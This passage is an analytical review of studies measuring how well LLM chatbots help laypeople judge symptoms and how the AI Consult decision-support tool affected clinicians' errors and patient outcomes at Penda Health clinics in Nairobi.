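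Each participant chose the kind of care the patient in a scenario needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to that choice. The choice of care counted as correct only if it matched the three doctors' choice exactly. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on a list that combined the diagnoses of four other doctors.

Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models. The control group's rates in the table come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

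| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with a chatbot | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Participants with their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The control group named a relevant condition significantly more often than any of the chatbot groups. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times theirs (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). That interval is somewhat too narrow because the analysis treated two answers from the same person as independent, but the difference is too large to be explained by this. The four groups did about equally well at judging the level of care needed, and all tended to underestimate the urgency.

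The models could identify the conditions on their own, so nearly all of the failure in the first column arose when people used them. In the second column, the models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so even users who followed their advice perfectly would often have chosen the wrong level.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in the first column. It counted any match as a success and did not penalize wrong answers, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

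### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions the chatbots mentioned in each conversation. A relevant one came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. The drop from the models' 95% to the users' 34.5% was about 60 points, of which about 26 were lost because the chatbot didn't mention a relevant condition and about 34 were lost after it had.

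Missing information explains part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only some of the necessary facts. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a user who didn't say where the stomach pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the patient in the scenario had gallstones.

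The Star attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That seems to be a misreading of the 16 incomplete first messages, some of which the users later corrected. It is also harsh, because people can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. The 58-year-old woman might mention her cough and fever but leave out her breathlessness because she puts it down to being unfit. A doctor would ask about her breathing, but a chatbot that answers immediately may tell her that she has a cold.

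The chatbots also made mistakes. Two of them started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Another two focused on a single term in the user's message that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the same conversation, one recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026). The one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was correctly advised to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room. The difference in wording has some relevance, because doctors treat a sudden headache worse than any before it as a warning sign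 of a bleed. But a patient doesn't know that the word she chooses could change the advice, and the chatbot could have asked how the headache began.

The second loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, when users chose their answers. Chatbots named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Of the conditions users then gave as their answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

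The identity for assisted accuracy puts an upper limit on *R*, the rate at which users took up a good suggestion. If the model counts as right whenever a relevant condition came up in the conversation, *m* is 69%. Users were right at most 34.5% of the time, so *R* is at most about 50%, even if they never found a relevant condition by themselves.

Some of this may be under-reliance, but users can also fail to adopt a suggestion without distrusting it. One of the researchers, a general practitioner, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they summarised their answer. They also had little to help them choose among the suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a chatbot's apparent confidence is a poor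 guide. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots without users and found that 95.6% of the models' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the models had judged less urgent than they were.

Another participant in Bean's trial held back a symptom and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions. Withholding a symptom gives the user some independent evidence, but it also makes the chatbot's first answer more likely to be wrong.

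Getting the chatbots to mention relevant conditions more often would not alone have made them better than a search engine. If a relevant condition had come up in 95% of conversations and users had still adopted it half the time, they would have named one in about 48% of cases, compared with 47% in the control group.

### Why simulated patients missed the problem

Developers can test a medical chatbot cheaply by having another LLM play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios and the same three models. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, consult the chatbot and answer the two questions. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times.

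The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the results for people. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to how well people did on the same scenarios, so developers could not have used them to find the scenarios that people would struggle with.

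A simulated patient takes its symptoms directly from the scenario and can describe them clearly, so less information is likely to be lost before it reaches the chatbot. It can probably also identify a good suggestion, because instructing GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge does not remove what it learned in training. Ten runs of one model also resemble each other far more than ten members of the public do.

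Simulated patients can reveal the effects of a patient's bias if they are designed to have that bias. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), simulated patients discussed 1,273 exam cases with six models. When the patients gave a full and neutral account, the models' accuracy stayed within 6 points of their ordinary exam scores. When the patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis of their own, accuracy fell by between 7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 39 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo), even though the conversation still included the facts that contradicted the patient.

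Zuo and colleagues kept all the clinical facts in both versions, so their simulation could not show what happens when patients leave some out. They also scored the model's final answer rather than the patient's. When they gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, accuracy with the biased patients rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. They attribute the gain to separating conversation from diagnosis, but o1-mini may simply be better at diagnosis.

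The models' scores on exam questions predicted the trial's results no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

### Symptom reports for a chatbot or a physician

People may also describe their symptoms less well because they are writing to a machine. Moritz Reis and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 500 people, reported in *Reduced symptom reporting quality during human–chatbot versus human–physician interactions* (2026). Participants imagined having an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms and wrote a report. The researchers told some of them that an AI chatbot would read it and the others that a physician would. An LLM then scored how useful each report was for judging urgency. The researchers had validated the LLM's ratings with physicians.

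Reports for the supposed chatbot were less useful and shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6, according to *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026), an article from the University of Würzburg. The same pattern appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

The difference of 27 characters is about the length of "and my neck has gone stiff", a detail that could change the advice for someone with a bad headache. But the extra characters could equally be a greeting and a thank-you that people write to a doctor and omit for a chatbot, so the usefulness scores are better evidence than the length.

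The researchers' main explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an AI only matches people to standard patterns and can't account for what is particular about them. Someone who believes this has little reason to supply details. Bartsch also mentions privacy worries and doubts about diagnosis by algorithm. The experiment varied only the supposed reader, so its results can't be used to separate these explanations.

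This effect is also unlikely to account for much of the loss in Bean's trial. Reports written for the chatbot were only about a tenth shorter, and people writing to a physician may leave out important symptoms too, but a physician can ask follow-up questions. Reis and colleagues recommend that developers show users examples of good descriptions and have the chatbot ask for missing details.

### A chatbot that interviews its users

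*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the second of these recommendations with people who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 American users of Google's Fitbit app completed a conversation with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned users to one of five versions of the chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four asked about the symptoms, using either a doctor's standard list of questions or questions the model chose.

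Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, which the researchers used as the reference standard. A version was right if its list of up to five conditions included that diagnosis. Accuracy averaged about 28% higher with the four interviewing versions than with the user-guided one. It was 77.5% for the versions with standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking questions seems to matter more than how the questions are chosen.

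The researchers also had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and list their own diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were significantly more accurate. Breda and colleagues conclude that it outperforms board-certified clinicians in the real world, but the clinicians in the study could not question or examine anyone. Some participants had also been diagnosed before they used the chatbot, so they might have described their illness in terms they had picked up from their doctor, which would have made the chatbot's task easier.

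The experiment is good evidence that interviewing reduces the first loss in Bean's trial. It is no evidence about the second, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list rather than what users concluded from it. A person with a list of five conditions, one of them probably right, still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor today.

### ChatGPT Health without its users

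OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on its own in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 vignettes and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. The table covers the 30 vignettes with only one acceptable answer.

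| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The result in the last row, reported under headlines such as *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, came from four emergency vignettes. These covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency. It may have trouble with emergencies that are still developing, but two illnesses are too few to estimate how often it misses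 emergencies in general.

Its safeguards were also inconsistent. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses for one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case.

Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient, because real users leave out symptoms. But it was strict in one respect, because the instructions did not let the chatbot ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the original vignettes through six other models to examine how much such rules matter. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health.

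On the four emergency vignettes, the six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as patients' messages, the models underestimated the urgency in 50% of prose answers and 21% of single-letter answers. All the prose answers counted as errors told the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders placed in the 24–48 hour category. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 did better in prose. It recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but picked the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts.

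These results make any single error rate for a chatbot hard to interpret. They don't show that the prose advice was safe, because "today" may be too late for someone whose asthma is getting worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 60% of the prose answers told the patient to seek more urgent care if a further sign was present. How good that advice is depends on whether a frightened person checks for the sign and judges it correctly, which a test without people can't measure.

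### Newer models and the people who use them

OpenAI responded to Bean's trial by saying that its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Some newer models make few triage errors in tests without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In high-risk cases, the figures were 8%, 16% and 22%.

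Giving models more medical knowledge could help users choose the right level of care, because the models in Bean's trial often chose the wrong level even without users. It could do little to help users name conditions, because those models already named them correctly 95% of the time on their own. Improvement there would have to come from better questions or clearer answers.

None of these tests of newer models measured what users concluded, so they can't show whether the gap between the model and its users has narrowed. The general practitioner on Bean's team writes that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The test of ChatGPT Health can't support this claim about communication, because it had no users. OpenAI's internal data on model errors also involved no users, so it can't refute the claim.

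Bean's participants were also paid £2.25 to judge somebody else's symptoms. Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial of GPT-4 with physicians, told CNA that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. They would have more reason to be thorough, and they could answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But they might be frightened, and they would have to describe their symptoms without a written account to work from.

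Studies of real patients have limitations too. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 people in China who kept diaries for four weeks about using LLMs around their medical visits. The researchers excluded ten others because their entries were too brief or irrelevant. People who write little in a diary may also tell a chatbot little, so the study may have excluded the users most likely to get poor advice.

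A randomized trial registered in China, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, could measure reliance more directly than Bean's study because its participants answer twice instead of once. They first guess at a common illness unaided, then use either the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine.

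## A language model that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult reads a patient's electronic record while the clinician fills it in, so the clinician does not have to describe the case or ask a question, as they would with a chatbot. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. These officers treat everything from colds to chest pain, often without a specialist to consult.

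Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. Whenever the clinician finishes one and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds:

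- **Green:** a tick appears, meaning that the model has found no problem.
- **Yellow:** a bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up appears, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. She can still leave her decision as it is.

If a clinical officer at one of these clinics recorded the 58-year-old woman's cough and fever but not her vital signs, a red alert should appear, because Penda instructed the model to treat missing vital signs as critical. Another might appear if the officer later prescribed an antibiotic she didn't need.

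### From a button to a background check

The first version of Penda's tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, though use rose from 4% to 47% in that time. The paper attributes some of the underuse to overconfidence, since clinicians who feel sure of a diagnosis see no reason to ask for advice.

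*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports physicians' reviews of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still pressed a button to use the tool. In 62% of these visits, clinicians left their notes unchanged after pressing it. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians therefore ignored much of the good advice but kept out fewer than half of the harmful recommendations, although they may have already planned some of those actions. The reviewers judged the guidance consistent with local guidelines in all but 14 visits, including at least 101 of the 115 with harmful recommendations, so following the guidelines evidently did not make the advice safe for every patient.

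The background version prevents one kind of under-reliance, because clinicians don't have to decide to ask for advice. The clinician also writes down her own judgment before she sees the model's advice, so the model can't anchor her first impression. But her judgment is part of the model's input, and in Everett's trial GPT-4 often repeated the diagnoses that physicians had given it. AI Consult might fail to flag a plausible wrong diagnosis for the same reason.

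The tool also depends on what is in the record. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his recorded heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If nobody had measured the boy's heart rate, the tool could only have prompted staff to do so.

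### When to interrupt

Alerts that interrupt clinicians too often can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention because so many alerts are unimportant. If they close pop-ups without reading them, they will eventually miss an important one.

Penda changed the tool several times to prevent this. Early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how clinicians worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A software fault also triggered a new check of half-written notes each time a clinician acknowledged an alert, which produced more pop-ups. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians would wait in case an alert was coming.

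The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

Even so, about 45% of visits drew a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the record. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which would mean two or three red alerts an hour. Some were plainly mistaken, and one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

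### Fewer rated errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study by Korom and colleagues compares 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. The abstract gives the number of visits as 39,849, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran in a hidden "shadow mode", so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

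OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits using the written records. The physicians did not know about AI Consult or which group each visit belonged to. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers visits from 1 March onwards, and the error rates in its first two columns are approximations inferred from the reported reductions.

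| | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

When the researchers adjusted for differences among clinicians, clinics and patients, the reduction in investigation errors was no longer statistically significant, but the other three reductions were.

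Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The error rates are therefore unreliable, but random disagreement between blinded raters is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote about 600 characters per visit, and those without it wrote 490. If two clinicians both listened to a patient's chest but only one wrote it down, the raters could have marked the other as having made an error. The longer notes may explain part of the large improvement in history-taking, but they are a weaker explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions, since both groups' notes list the drugs.

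Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. The models' ratings showed larger reductions than the physicians' did for history-taking (46%) and treatment (19% to 22%). The researchers suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure people aim at can improve without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure. If clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfied one LLM, those notes would probably satisfy another.

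OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of its authors. It now cites the result in presenting ChatGPT for Healthcare, so it had a commercial interest in a favorable result. Random allocation and blinded rating limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the comparison, but it could still have affected how the researchers presented the findings, for instance their projection that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda.

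### How much a green tick is worth

The ratings also show how well the colours matched the physicians' judgment. This table gives the share of visits with an error in each part of care, grouped by the last signal for that part, including signals hidden in shadow mode.

| Last signal | Error in investigations | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
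| Yellow | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were about twice as common after red as after green. For investigations, the colour did not predict errors. After a green tick, physicians still found errors in one in five diagnoses and one in three treatments.

Penda intended the green tick to show that the software was running and had raised no concern, but Njeri compares the tool's feedback to a superior telling her "you're doing okay". A clinician who takes the tick as approval may stop looking for errors and so overlook one that the model has missed (an error of omission). The study did not test whether green ticks made clinicians less careful.

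### Coaching clinicians to respond

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last signal for at least one part of the record was red. The share started at 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda's reviewers found that the alerts were generally sound and worried that clinicians were ignoring them.

In March 2025 Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and managers coached clinicians individually. Each clinician also learned what share of her visits were left in red and how she ranked among her peers. Penda asked clinicians who usually wrote their notes after a visit to write them while the patient was still there. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult but stayed at 40% among the others.

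Korom and colleagues say this support made the tool more effective. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month (margin of error from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction) and by 12.7% afterwards. But the two margins overlap, and the reduction in investigation errors was slightly larger in the first month. Penda had also fixed long delays in the software, and the clinicians had gained practice. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the coaching.

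A drawback of ranking clinicians by this rate is that they can lower it by correcting mistakes, but also by following wrong alerts or rewording their notes. The raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis was left in red, so clinicians sometimes had good reason to overrule the model. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians left no visits in red, which may be too few.

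Initial red signals also fell from 45% to 35% of visits with the tool, while staying at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, the opposite of the deskilling that Budzyń's team suspected in Polish endoscopists. That is plausible, but clinicians could also have learned what to write to prevent a pop-up. Switching the tool off for some clinicians and examining their decisions would help distinguish these explanations.

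Patients can be harmed when clinicians ignore alerts or don't see them. Staff reported 12 safety incidents during the study, including one death in each group, and the model had produced red alerts for both patients who died. One patient's clinician was in the group without the tool and so was not shown the alert. The other's may never have seen the alerts, because the pop-ups were unreliable in the first weeks. Korom and colleagues found no incident in which the advice had caused harm. But incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem, so they are a poor way to detect harm from advice that seemed reasonable.

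### Whether patients benefited

Four days after that study ended, a trial began at all 16 clinics to test whether AI Consult improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), report that 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to use the record system with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

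The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failure.

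| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalized or died | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a benefit. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which matches the drop in the adjusted odds, but the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI Consult.

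The adjustment could reverse the direction of the effect because patients seen with and without the tool were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose treatment at clinic A fails for 3% of patients seen with the tool and 4% of those seen without it, and at clinic B for 0.5% with it and 1% without. If 800 of 1,000 patients seen with the tool go to clinic A, but only 200 of 1,000 seen without it do, there will be 25 failures with the tool and 16 without. The tool would look harmful overall even though it helped at both clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

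Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians fully followed 195 of these 1,000 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those, the clinician had not fully followed the alert, so clinicians who saw red alerts erred mainly by relying on them too little. Unlike in March, Penda had added no incentives to use the tool for this trial.

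University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasizes a secondary result. In 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating from the physicians with the tool were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the physicians again rated records, and clinicians could use the software to copy the model's suggestions into them.

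Separate checks on particular decisions showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C whose antibiotic treatment the researchers assessed, 42% were treated correctly with AI Consult and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the assessed adults when they had the tool and 5.5% when they did not. Neither difference was statistically significant.

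### Fewer errors without healthier patients

The two studies are compatible. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but the earlier study gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the errors that AI Consult prevented were as dangerous as the rest, reducing errors by 12.7% would reduce failures from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. The benefit would be smaller if some failures occurred despite correct treatment, or larger if red alerts caught the most dangerous errors.

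A reduction of 2.5 failures per 1,000 is well within the trial's margin of error. Under the trial's assumptions about power and clustering, detecting it would take nearly 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need a similar number to detect a meaningful difference.

Most rated errors also do no visible harm within two weeks. The raters in the first study found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult, while 2% of the trial's patients without it had a treatment failure. Many of Penda's patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. A needless antibiotic is still an error, but the harm it causes may be a side effect or a resistant infection in someone else. Missed high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke.

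Patients' later behaviour can make bad care look good. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could lead more patients to return to a clinic and so appear to cause treatment failures.

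The trial may also have missed or underestimated any benefit of AI Consult because some clinicians in its control group had used the tool before. If the trial allocated clinicians independently of the earlier study, about half of the control group had probably used it until days before the trial. Anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike, as would advice from colleagues who still had it.

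### Other clinics

Penda is an unusual place to test such a tool. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls Penda's focus on quality "uniquely strong". An earlier system of automatic reminders, along with other work on quality, had raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this left less room for improvement and that the tool might help more in clinics with fewer resources.

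Those clinics might also find it harder to use. Penda had electronic records, programmers who could fix the alerts, and staff who could coach clinicians. The model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, and in an analysis added afterwards, antibiotic spending fell by 15 cents per patient. But the four cents do not cover the programmers' and coaches' time or any extra time with patients. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, although in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic that installed the software without this support might get results closer to those of Penda's first weeks, when clinicians left about as many problems flagged red as colleagues who could not see the alerts.
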